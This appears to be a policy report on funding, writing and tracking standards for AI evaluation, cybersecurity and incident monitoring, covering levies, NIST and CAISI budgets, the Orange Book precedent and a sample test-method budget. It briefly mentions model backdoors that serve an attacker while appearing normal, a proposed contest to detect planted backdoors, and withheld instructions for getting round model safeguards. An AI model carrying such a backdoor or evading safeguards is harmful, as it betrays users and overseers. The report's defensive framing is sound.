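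An auditor in 2028 could assess a developer against the developer's own policy, the wording of the law, the auditor's own checklist or a published standard. Only a published standard would let a buyer compare different firms' audits of two developers. But an ISO/IEC project that started in October 2026 and ran for 36 months would finish in late 2029, after the first Illinois audits. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, wants Congress to establish testing standards, though Congress would face the same shortage of reliable tests.

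Without a published standard, companies may end up writing the rules that courts apply to them, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026). When the standards behind a law such as the EU's AI Act are late, a company still has to show that it complies, so it writes its own account of what counts as accurate enough. If its AI system later harms someone, that account will be central to what the court or regulator examines, and there may be nothing else to judge the company by.

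Cofone proposes testing any rule or standard by whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. EN 304 223, the draft logging standard and the European draft on risk management would all fail this test at important points, because they leave central choices to the company. Publishing a standard therefore does not necessarily solve the problem.

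One of Cofone's examples is the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families and disproportionately targeted parents with immigrant backgrounds. There was no published standard for an acceptable error rate or adequate human review, which may be why nothing outside the authority forced a correction. But a standard would have helped only if somebody had measured the error rate and had the power to stop the programme.

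His American example is better evidence for public involvement. US law bans hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but it doesn't say how to measure those disparities. Federal guidelines from 1978 explained how to compare pass rates, how big a gap counted as a problem, and what kind of study could show that a test predicted job performance. Public agencies can evidently write usable measurement rules, but they don't always keep them up to date. The guidelines were written for pencil-and-paper tests, and no agency has produced an equivalent for AI hiring tools.

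Cofone blames the standards gap on underfunded bodies, on industry participants' incentive to keep specifications loose, and on the different vocabularies of lawyers and engineers. Money helps most directly with the first of these causes. He suggests that research funders ask for frameworks that both lawyers and engineers can use, and that the two professions draft rules together instead of taking turns. He doesn't expect either change to close the gap on its own.

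### Shouldn't the developers pay?

Frontier developers can afford to pay for standards. The hypothetical test method would cost OpenAI about as much as six days of its search for past incidents like the Medicare breach. Taxpayers could fairly ask why they should pay for such a company's quality mark.

The free-rider argument can apply even to rich companies, because they can also prefer to let their rivals pay. But it holds only if each company would gain less than the total cost. If an agreed test would win one developer a $10 million contract, that developer should be willing to pay the full $3 million cost itself, without a subsidy.

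Industry already does much of the work on standards. Companies lend engineers to committees, and the Appia Foundation's members plan to publish criteria for assessors for free. Industry can also run security regimes with some power to enforce them. RAND examined seven American security compliance frameworks, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the oversight bodies included both federal agencies and industry consortia.

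The objection to relying on industry is that companies that supply the experts can shape the text. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung list industry capture and reduced democratic accountability among the drawbacks of private standard-setting, because industry employees are heavily represented on the committees. It is hard to say how often this makes AI standards weaker. The European risk management draft lets providers decide what risk is acceptable, which suits companies, but a committee of independent scientists might also have hesitated to set a numerical limit.

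Other groups besides AI companies have money and an interest in standards. Brundage wants several independent sources of demand, including government and company buyers, investors and insurers, partly to guard against capture. An insurer that has to pay for a model's mistakes would want an accurate failure rate, but it would care less about harm that no policy covers, such as patients unknowingly getting slightly worse care.

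### Fees and levies

Standards bodies often recover some of their costs by selling copies. Swann notes that free access would spread standards more widely but would put the funding for developing them at risk. At $250 a copy, the test method would have to sell 12,000 copies to cover its $3 million cost. A specialised method might sell only 500, which would bring in $125,000.

Charging some buyers more than others could help, and Swann suggests developing this approach. An AI standards body could give hospitals and universities free copies and charge developers the full price. But a developer might borrow a copy or do without rather than pay $300,000, so somebody would have to make payment compulsory to collect that much. In the 1990s, the US Office of Technology Assessment suggested that funding arrangements might contribute to problems such as trade disputes over standards, according to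 Spring and Weiss (1994) in *Financing the Standards Development Process*.

A compulsory levy deals with free riding directly. In the invented example, each of the ten developers would pay $0.3 million, which would cover the full cost of the method, including the part that benefits only the public. Each would still have a net gain of $0.2 million, and taxpayers would pay nothing. A levy is also arguably fairer than a subsidy, since the developers' products create the need for the test.

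There is a precedent in American accounting. Listed companies pay compulsory fees that fund the regulator of their auditors and the board that writes US accounting standards. The companies can't withhold the money if they dislike a rule, but they can still lobby against it.

An AI levy would be awkward to design. A flat fee would burden a start-up far more than a company like Google, so the levy would probably have to rise with revenue. A national levy would miss foreign developers unless it applied to anyone who sold in the country. If two companies paid most of it, they could expect officials to listen to them. The law should therefore separate the companies that pay from the people who choose the projects, and give scientists, buyers and the public seats on the body that spends the money.

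The main weakness of a levy is that the money would arrive too late. A $100,000 surcharge on each of ten developers' annual audits would raise $1 million a year. If the audits began in 2028, the surcharge would not cover the $3 million method until the end of 2030, but auditors would need the method in 2028. Governments could advance the money now and recover it through the levy. I think this is the fairest answer to the complaint about rich developers, if "fair" means that those who create the need for a test should eventually pay for it.

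Brundage and colleagues would spread the cost more widely. They ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits, and they ask governments, among others, to fund research that would make more demanding audits possible. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A levy could also reduce that dependence if a public body chose the auditors and paid them from the proceeds.

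### Meetings, science and politics

A subsidy could easily produce more meetings without better tests, because travel grants are simple to administer and a funder can count the delegates they pay for. JTC 21 already had plenty of delegates when its drafts fell behind schedule, and more would have helped only if they had the technical expertise the committee was short of.

Travel grants are still useful, because a patients' group or a small country may have no other way to attend. To find out whether a test works, though, a funder would do better to pay several laboratories to run the same draft method on the same model and publish how far their results differ. It could pay in stages and stop if the laboratories couldn't agree. Even a failed trial would give the committee a reason not to standardise the method.

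State money also brings political direction. For example, an executive order issued on the day of the White House accord told the US government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where legally possible, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard. NIST is a federal agency, so it may have to change the terms in its drafts for reasons unrelated to measurement. An international committee with its own agreed vocabulary would then have to translate those terms.

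Hennessy, in *European standardization in flux*, finds that the EU has a range of effective ways to intervene in technical standard-setting, but warns that using them could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standards. The Commission has good reason to check that a standard supports the law, but a funder that wanted a particular country's models to get a particular score would be harder to defend.

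Companies that fund standards also have preferences, so refusing public money wouldn't make a committee neutral. It would be harder for one minister to dictate the result if several governments shared the funding, grants lasted longer than an election cycle, and funded laboratories had to publish their data. These protections suit standards for measurement better than standards that limit acceptable risk, because elected governments have a legitimate say in how much risk to accept but not in how many questions a model answered correctly.

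### The Orange Book and its successors

Governments have paid for computer security standards before, with disappointing results. In the 1960s, computers that several people could use at once created a risk that users would read each other's files. Defence and intelligence agencies needed to keep classified data from ordinary users, and many experts thought the answer was to set standards and test systems against them. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study published by Microsoft, Baker calls that approach "at best a partial success", though he thinks it is still the closest thing to an answer.

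The best-known attempt was the US government's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces it to a 1972 report for the Air Force. The report estimated that the lack of computers able to handle several levels of classified information cost $100 million a year, and proposed a research programme to produce them. Government agencies then funded several prototypes. In the late 1970s the Defense Department began developing criteria for judging commercial products instead, and in 1981 it set up a centre to evaluate those products.

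The Orange Book failed despite heavy investment by both the government and vendors. According to Lipner, the evaluations were slow and expensive, and they emphasised features that customers didn't value. A military agency might need to keep secret and top-secret files apart on one machine, but few other buyers had that problem. Vendors lost interest. A government that designed AI tests around its own intelligence work could make the same mistake, and the hospital would still have no useful measure of its letters.

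Certificates could also be misleading. Schneier (2001) recalled in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* that Windows NT received an Orange Book security rating, but only for a machine with no network connection or removable disks. An AI model tested without the tools and patient records it will use in a hospital would receive a similarly limited certificate.

An international scheme called the Common Criteria eventually replaced the Orange Book. Under it, more than a dozen countries recognised evaluations by each other's accredited laboratories, an arrangement AI developers would welcome. But Kash (2007), in *Faulty criteria*, criticised the scheme for emphasising form over content and for being too rigid to keep up with technology. This is one informed opinion from a magazine commentary, but mutual recognition does not make up for a poor test.

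Public bodies can also overcorrect. NIST tried to issue federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s and later reversed course. Its recent risk frameworks are voluntary and avoid concrete metrics and outcomes. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, attributes this open-ended style to the earlier failure. Choi thinks that failure reflected difficulties inherent in software development that remain today, and doubts that federal standards will be a "silver bullet".

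This history is a strong argument against using public money to build a large certification scheme early. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that experts from eight fields who took part in the company's project agreed that early design choices are hard to undo. The history is a weaker argument against funding trials to find out whether a test works, which cost less and don't create an industry of certifiers with an interest in keeping the test. A government could fund these trials first and let buyers see whether the results helped them before making anything compulsory.

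### Where the case holds up

Evaluation has the strongest claim on public money. The public gets most of the benefit from a reliable test for dangerous capabilities, while a developer may lose sales or have to delay a release if its model does badly. A voluntary consortium is therefore likely to underfund such a test or make it too lenient. The money should go first to research and trials between laboratories, because a committee can't base a good test method on a measurement that nobody trusts. A levy or a consortium could probably cover most of the cost of commercial quality tests, such as a test of discharge letters, because developers, hospitals and insurers would gain from them.

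In cybersecurity, developers already have a reason to protect their weights, and EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 cover the basics. A general subsidy would mostly replace money that companies ought to spend anyway. The case for public funding is stronger for threats that harm other people, such as a stolen model that criminals use against hospitals, or a backdoor that serves an attacker while the model appears to work normally. Governments could usefully pay for staged attacks to find out which defences work. The Orange Book is the most relevant precedent here, so governments should publish what the attacks reveal before they write detailed product requirements.

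Money is a smaller part of the problem for post-deployment monitoring. An incident report format costs little to write, and companies hold most of the information that would go in it. A legal duty to report within 48 hours might have made OpenAI tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach sooner, whereas a grant to a standards committee wouldn't have. Public money would still be needed for a body to receive the reports and staff to read them, especially when the people at risk aren't the developer's customers. Because this cost recurs every year, it is a good candidate for a levy.

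## How could governments fund the work, and what do they spend now?

Governments spend tens of millions of dollars a year on public institutes that test AI models, but their accounts rarely show how much of this goes towards standards. Governments can also pay for research, experts' time, shared test facilities, committee staff or free copies of finished standards. They can also favour suppliers that meet the standards when buying products and services, which requires no grant.

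### Core budgets for public institutes

A core budget pays for an institute's permanent staff, computing and test maintenance. It mainly helps with the shortage of experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit testing specialists who could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

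CAISI, the NIST centre that tests advanced models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, and the same amount in each of the two previous years. The $10 million is a maximum. Congress provided "up to" that amount for CAISI, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work (quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*).

CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays to upgrade federal computer systems. With the loan, CAISI's total funding this year is about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Borrowing is a poor way to pay for permanent work. Since May 2025 the agency that runs the fund has given priority to full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).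 Repaying the whole loan would take a full year of CAISI's appropriation at the present level.

The table lists the sums under discussion for CAISI. A dash means that no figure is confirmed.

| Source | Amount for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million over two years | Loan |
| Administration's fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | Proposal to Congress |
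| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Representative Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| House fiscal 2027 spending bill | — | House committee approved it in May 2026 |
| Senate fiscal 2027 spending bill | — | Draft released on 12 November 2026 |

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. An authorisation doesn't provide any money, so Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises money until September 2032, but the section that sets up the centre expires five years after it becomes law. If the bill became law in January 2027, the centre would lose its legal basis about eight months before the authorisation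 ran out.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, calls $20 million insufficient and estimates that CAISI will need "closer to $100 million a year". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know what the work would cost. Transformer's sources say instead that the amendments were never formally introduced, because a House rule then limited the authorisation to $20 million. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat also favour more than $20 million. The $100 million figure is a politician's informed guess, and nobody has published a breakdown of how it would be spent.

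The administration's request of $27 million is an increase of $16.053 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for the July hearing. About $11 million of the increase would go towards evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million towards researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts.

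Congress has not settled any of this. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI among the research fields it supports at NIST and two other agencies. The committee majority's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists a proposed $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate sum for CAISI. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that by 17 November the committee's chair had not announced a meeting to debate the bills, and the government was running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December. Stopgap funding usually holds agencies near the previous year's level, which would be $10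 million for CAISI.

More money wouldn't necessarily produce better standards, because an institute can test models without sharing what it learns. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. H.R. 9363 would let the director decide whether to publish and would bar the centre from disclosing a company's information without the company's consent. There are good reasons to withhold results such as instructions for getting round a model's safeguards, but a standards committee can't use a test method it hasn't seen. A funder could require CAISI to publish its test methods and their error rates even when it withholds the results for a particular model.

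### Which of this is money for standards?

Two of the seven duties that H.R. 9363 lists for the centre directly concern standards. One is to support NIST's laboratories in developing standards and getting companies to adopt them, and the other is to check whether companies do. The bill doesn't divide the $20 million among the seven duties. It would also rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security".

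An outsider can't tell how much NIST spends on sending people to SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and how much on testing a new model. The fiscal 2026 appropriation gives CAISI $10 million for "research, standards, and testing" without dividing the money among them. NIST's accounts used to have a heading for "Standards Coordination and Special Programs", but it covered all technologies. The fiscal 2027 request replaces the old headings with seven new ones and puts AI under "Critical and Emerging Technology Measurement and Standards".

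NIST's total budget is an even worse guide to its spending on AI. Under the request, AI spending would rise from $56 million to $73 million, while the total would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million. *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) shows that $662 million of the larger total was for projects championed by individual members of Congress. Another $175 million was for a programme that advises small manufacturers.

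NIST's main research account received about $844 million in fiscal 2026, excluding one-off projects. The administration's request would cut that to $729 million and the House bill to $725 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, a reduction of about 14% in either case. Under H.R. 9363, CAISI would support NIST's laboratories in writing standards, but this account funds those laboratories. Congress could easily end up paying for more evaluators while leaving NIST with fewer people to turn their methods into standards.

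### The UK, Canada and the EU

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. That implies nearly $90 million a year if the comparison includes CAISI's loan, or nearly $60 million if it doesn't. Most of this money is for research and evaluating models, although UK AISI also coordinates the international Network of testing institutes. In 2025 the UK announced a separate, much smaller fund of £11 million for new methods of assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems. These methods may eventually lead to a standard, but the fund doesn't pay a committee to write one.

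Canada's accounts separate the two purposes more clearly. Its 2021 federal budget set aside C$8.6 million over five years for AI standards, or about C$1.7 million a year, and its 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, or C$10 million a year. If other countries separated the two this way, we could tell whether they spend too little on standards or merely less than they spend on testing.

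The EU puts more emphasis on participation. EU law allows the Commission to give grants to the European standards bodies, and to organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests on those bodies' committees. The EU also funds StandICT.eu, which gives individual experts grants to work on digital standards. These grants cover many technologies besides AI, so their total does not show how much the EU spends on AI standards.

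### Research grants and shared test facilities

Grants for pre-standardisation research pay universities and laboratories to check whether a test works before a standards committee adopts it. They address the problem of unreliable tests, which hinders the development of evaluation standards.

Such grants often fail because researchers can build a reputation by creating a new benchmark, but usually not by repeating someone else's in a second laboratory. A funder that asks for "research on AI evaluation" will probably get more new benchmarks. Funders should pay specifically for repetition, and release the last instalment only when the laboratories have published their data, including data from failed trials.

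In the United States, much of this research depends on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information science. The administration wants to cut the NSF's budget from $8.8 billion to $4 billion. The House bill would provide $7 billion and the Senate bill $8.8 billion. The administration's cut would reduce the number of people able to study AI measurement, even if Congress funded CAISI generously.

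Shared facilities help people who have a good idea for a test but can't afford to run it. The NSF's National AI Research Resource, a pilot that received $30 million in fiscal 2026, gives outside researchers access to computing and data. The CREATE AI Act would make it permanent. The bill would also add access to AI models and to "testbeds" (controlled places to try out AI systems) linked to a project with NIST, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The House Science Committee approved its version of the bill 29–0 in June.

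The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February 2026, would set up testbeds at NIST, the NSF and the Energy Department's national laboratories. It would also require federal science agencies to publish at least 20 datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The datasets are meant to help people build AI for fields such as medicine and transport. They would be useful for training models but much less useful for testing them, because developers could train on the published answers.

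A reference dataset for testing needs a small public sample, so that developers can see what the test involves, and a larger hidden part that only the testers can use. Someone has to guard the hidden part, correct its mistakes and replace questions that leak. Governments tend to fund the launch of such projects but neglect the upkeep. If a medical dataset hasn't been updated for five years, a model may lose marks for recommending what is now the right drug.

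The same Senate bill would create an alliance of countries to cooperate on AI standards, and would exclude China unless it met certain trade conditions. The alliance might agree on a method quickly. But China votes in ISO and the IEC, so getting the method adopted there would still require support from countries that had no part in writing it.

### Experts' time, travel and secretariats

A funder can widen a committee's membership by paying people whose employers have no commercial reason to send them. In the case of the hospital group's discharge letters, it might pay a pharmacist, an engineer from a small software firm and someone from a patients' organisation. The money removes a barrier to taking part, but it doesn't create expertise, which the European committee JTC 21 was short of.

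An expert who flies to a three-day meeting may need another three weeks to read the drafts, try out the method and write comments. A grant that covers only the flight favours people who have spare time or whose employers give them time for this work. Paying for days worked would be fairer, and the funder could ask to see the comments. The funder should also require experts to disclose other income from AI developers, or it may subsidise those developers' own consultants.

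Hiring rules matter as well as pay. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service process, with salaries up to the vice-president's. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove that limit, then withdrew it. A country that wants its public scientists to write standards needs to give them time for committee work, because otherwise urgent model tests will always come first.

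A secretariat organises ballots, circulates drafts and tracks comments. Its funding goes to a national standards body, which for SC 42 is ANSI. Paying for a professional editor could also save experts much work. On the European risk management draft, for example, an editor could have grouped duplicate requests for changes and drafted replies to the simple ones. An editor couldn't have settled how much risk is acceptable, so a well-staffed secretariat may only help a committee reach its disagreements of substance sooner.

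This is cheap compared with funding a testing institute, but the country that pays for a secretariat gains some influence over the timetable and the handling of comments. Several governments could share the cost of an editor to make that influence less one-sided.

### Free copies and purchasing rules

To make a standard free, a government would normally have to compensate the body that sells it. Free access mostly helps readers outside the large companies. ISO charges 204 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 27090, which is negligible for a frontier developer. A small firm that needs a dozen standards at that price would pay almost 2,500 francs, and a patients' group might not buy any. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing certain harmonised standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. That argument is strongest for standards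 that give companies a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

Governments should pay for free access to a standard last, once the standard is specific enough to use, because free access doesn't make a vague standard usable.

Governments can also use purchasing rules to create demand for the work. A ministry of health could announce that from 2029 it will buy discharge-letter software only if the supplier reports its omission rate by an agreed method. Suppliers would have a reason to help finish the method even without a grant. The public would pay through higher prices. If an assessment costs $200,000, a supplier with 40 hospital customers needs to recover $5,000 from each, but one with two customers needs $100,000 from each. The rule could drive out small suppliers unless they could reuse evidence from the model's developer or get help with the first assessment.

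American agencies already buy cloud services in a similar way through FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks a service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result. MeriTalk reports that in November 2026 Senate appropriators welcomed efforts to improve FedRAMP but worried about the lack of detail on its new version's objectives and processes. An AI version would need clear criteria from the start, and it should avoid the Orange Book's mistake of requiring things that few other buyers want.

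### What has earlier funding achieved?

Encryption is probably the best precedent. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers from around the world to propose a replacement for an ageing American standard. Fifteen designs entered the competition, and specialists, including the designers of rival entries, spent years trying to break them. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. A later study, commissioned by NIST, estimated the standard's economic benefits at $250 billion or more over 20 years.

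That figure deserves some scepticism, because NIST paid for the study and the total is extrapolated from a survey. It also includes benefits that might have come anyway if companies had agreed on another cipher. The competition is more instructive, because NIST used a fairly small public programme to attract work from many people it didn't employ, and everyone could see the attacks and judge the results.

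AI testing is less suited to this, since there is no equally clear way to tell that an evaluation has failed, but some narrower problems would fit well. The Future of AI Innovation Act includes prize competitions, and one of these could ask teams to find backdoors that the organisers had planted in a set of models. The organisers would know where the backdoors were, so they could count both the ones each team found and the clean models it wrongly flagged.

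The evidence on AI institutes is much thinner. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several recent models list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's larger budget could explain the difference, but so could its closer links with the rest of its government, and the reports may not mention everything that CAISI found. Finding a flaw in one model also doesn't necessarily produce a method that other laboratories can use.

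Europe's experience gives some reason to doubt that paying people to attend standards meetings is enough. The EU had been funding wider participation for years when the AI Act standards fell behind schedule. But the delays might have been worse without the grants, which were partly meant to make standards fairer rather than faster.

### A budget for one test method

The previous section assumed that it would cost $3 million to develop a method for measuring how often AI models leave medicines out of discharge letters. Here is one way to reach roughly that figure. All the prices are assumptions, and the amounts are in thousands of dollars.

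| Item | Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Two people, then one in year 3, at $250,000 a year each with overheads | 500 | 500 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Reference dataset | 1,500 invented patient records, each taking two hours to write and check at $100 an hour | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Trials between laboratories | Two rounds with six laboratories, at $50,000 per laboratory per round | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
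| Independent experts | Five people for 30 days a year at $800 a day, with two trips a year at $3,000 each | 150 | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| Project editor | Half-time, at $150,000 a year for a full-time post | 75 | 75 | 75 | 225 |
| Free access | Compensation for 500 lost sales at $250 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| **Total** | | **1,025** | **1,325** | **600** | **2,950** |

In the first year the team would write the method and a set of fictional patient records, including some for patients who speak little English. Using fictional records avoids the privacy problems of real ones, but makes the test somewhat less realistic. In the second year the laboratories would try out the method while the committee voted on whether to start a project. SC 42 needs experts from at least five countries for a new project, so the budget pays for one expert from each of five countries. In the third year the committee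 would finish the draft and hold an eight-week ballot.

This timetable is realistic only for a Technical Specification. ISO/IEC 27090, a full standard with no test method in it, took about four years.

The dataset is large enough for a useful trial. Suppose a model leaves out a medicine in 2% of letters. If two laboratories each test it on all 1,500 records, their results should differ by more than one percentage point by chance at most about one time in 20. If the six laboratories' results differ by much more than that, the instructions are probably unclear somewhere. The second round would show whether the team had fixed the problem.

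A funder should decide in advance what result would end the project. If the funder stopped after the first trial, halfway through year 2, it would have spent about $1.7 million and saved nearly $1.3 million. The next team could also use the published account of why the method didn't work.

Salaries are the least certain assumption. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, which may be closer to what a developer would pay, the total would rise to $4.2 million. The budget also leaves out the cost of keeping the test current. Each year, replacing a third of the records would cost another $100,000. Without these replacements, the test would gradually become less useful as models learned the answers.

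This one method would cost just under $1 million a year, about a tenth of CAISI's current $10 million appropriation. CAISI could hardly develop a set of such tests on that budget while also evaluating new frontier models. A budget of $20 million or $27 million would be enough for several, if Congress reserved some of the increase for them.

### Matching the money to the problem

For evaluation, governments should first fund hidden reference datasets and trials between laboratories. Core budgets should come next, because someone has to maintain the tests and have access to unreleased models. It is too early for purchasing rules to set a pass mark, but public buyers could already ask suppliers to report the number of attempts, the prompts and the margin of error.

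Cybersecurity is further along, so governments can rely more on purchasing requirements. A defence ministry could require its AI supplier to state which of RAND's five security levels it meets and to let approved experts attack its systems. The supplier would pay for the ordinary protections and recover the cost through the contract. Public research money would do more good on problems that no supplier can yet solve, such as detecting backdoors.

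For post-deployment monitoring, a small grant for an editor and a few independent experts might help SC 42 finish its incident report format, but the staff who read the reports would need a core budget. One of the bills the House Science Committee approved in June would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems. That could be a start, but the programme would depend on what companies chose to send in.

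## How could governments track whether the standards are being written and used?

Suppose a government pays for an editor to help SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, finish its format for incident reports. Two years later, a minister asks what the money achieved. An official could answer at four levels:

- **Coverage:** which needs have a standards project.
- **Progress:** what stage each project has reached, and how late it is.
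- **Uptake:** who adopts the finished standard, cites it in a law or contract, or holds a certificate for it.
- **Effect:** whether models that meet the standard are safer, or test results more repeatable.

Coverage and progress are easy to count because standards bodies already keep records of their projects and ballots. Uptake is harder to measure because a company can follow a standard without telling anyone. Effect is the hardest to measure, but it is what matters to patients. The hospital group could have a full set of standards, published on time and named in every contract, and still send out letters that omit blood thinners.

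### What each measure would tell the minister

Coverage depends on who writes the list of needs. If 18 of 30 needs have a project, coverage is 60%. If an official then splits one of the covered needs into five, coverage rises to 65% (22 of 34), although no new project has started. A government should therefore settle the list before it starts measuring coverage.

The EU already has an official list in the Commission's request for standards to support the AI Act. But the request covers high-risk systems, so Europe could meet every item on it without producing a standard for testing general-purpose models. Expert surveys can help fill such gaps. In the rankings by Gekker and colleagues, the two subjects in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness were sharing information about incidents and managing the risks of AI agents. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports general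 agreement at a workshop that countries need to collaborate better on testing methods. It also reports that TNO, a Dutch research organisation, complained about the lack of openly accessible tools for assessing AI security.

Governments should measure progress against the original plan. The European group on risk management planned to reach the public enquiry ten months after starting work, but took almost 25. JTC 21, the committee responsible, adopted a new calendar in late 2025. An official who compared each project only with its latest timetable could report a very late draft as on schedule.

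The number of countries that have adopted a European Standard such as EN 304 223 is weak evidence of uptake, because national standards bodies have to adopt it whether or not any developer follows it. References in law are better evidence and are easy to find. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the Commission has cited its first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, in the Official Journal. That standard covers quality management, so there is still no cited harmonised standard for cybersecurity, evaluation or monitoring.

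A standard's effect is easy to misjudge. Suppose software from certified suppliers omits a medicine from 1% of letters, and software from other suppliers omits one from 2%. The standard may have halved the errors, or the better suppliers may have been certified sooner. A fairer comparison would follow the same suppliers before and after they adopt the standard, with different hospitals requiring it from different dates. If every hospital required it from the same date, a general improvement in AI models could be mistaken for an effect of the standard.

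Pharmacists should count the errors by checking a fixed sample of letters. Counting reported errors would be misleading, because a good monitoring standard should make people report more of them, at least at first.

### What the existing registers show

ISO gives each project a four-digit stage code. The first two digits show the stage and the last two show the step within it. For example, 40.20 means the enquiry ballot has opened, and 60.60 means ISO has published the standard. Anyone can look up the codes for free, so stalled projects are fairly easy to spot.

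These codes don't show what the document requires, though. A strict test method and a collection of vague advice both end up at 60.60. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all the European drafts and, according to the European Commission, found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together. Codes of this kind would have shown only that the committee was still drafting.

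| Tool | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's stage codes | Progress of each ISO project | Quality of the text; use by companies |
| AI Standards Hub (UK) | Published and draft standards from several bodies | Systematic evidence of use or effect |
| AI Standards Exchange Database (led by the ITU) | Standards and related publications from the ITU, ISO, the IEC and others | Systematic evidence of use or effect |
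| Rolling Plan for ICT Standardisation (EU) | Standards work that would support EU policies | Whether the resulting standards work |

The Hub and the ITU-led database save people from searching each body's website separately. But both list only documents that exist or are being written, so they don't show gaps. If an evaluator searches for a rule on how to score cheating and finds nothing, she can't tell whether nobody is writing one or the register is missing it. The registers' operators could publish the most common searches that return no results, which would be an inexpensive way to identify unmet needs.

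The Rolling Plan starts from policy, so it is more useful for coverage. The Commission updates it regularly and lists under each subject the standards work it wants. But the plan reflects the EU's priorities, which may differ from those of, for example, a hospital in Kenya.

Standards bodies also collect some information about uptake. When ISO reviews a standard, usually after five years, it asks national bodies whether their countries use it. For ISO/IEC 27090, the answers might not arrive until 2031.

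EU law also requires the European standards bodies to report to the Commission every year. ETSI's latest report (2025) includes information on the transparency of its standards and who takes part in writing them. Tracking whether the process is fair is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the standards make AI models safer.

### An assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers there led the work with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, and the contributors include the British Standards Institution and several AI developers, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent.

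The assessment has six dimensions and 22 indicators and uses public information up to 31 August 2026. It looks for arrangements that an outsider can check, from laws, standards and public institutions to model testing, compliance, the reporting of incidents, efforts to build expertise and work with other countries. The Conference says the results should not be read as a ranking.

Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation. They did worse on technical safety and evaluation, on verification and compliance, and on accountability and what the Conference calls "ecosystem governance". Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for indicators such as these:

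- reducing risks, limiting a system's permissions and controlling its deployment
- governing data, supply chains and open-source AI
- reporting incidents and sharing near misses

These criteria would detect part of the monitoring gap, because they show that most of the countries have no settled way to report incidents. They are less likely to show whether a reporting scheme works well. For example, a stable scheme could cover only released models, which would exclude the Medicare breach because it involved an unreleased one.

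The indicators on permissions and supply chains are relevant to cybersecurity. But a country whose developers all followed EN 304 223 could look well prepared regardless of which attackers those developers could withstand.

The assessment is least suited to tracking gaps in evaluation. For example, no single country among the 24 is responsible for the lack of an agreed rule for scoring cheating, and the gap would remain even if all of them opened well-funded testing institutes. The Conference recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations to produce comparable evidence. To track that, it would need to assess test methods as well as countries, for example by recording how many laboratories have repeated each test and how closely their results agreed.

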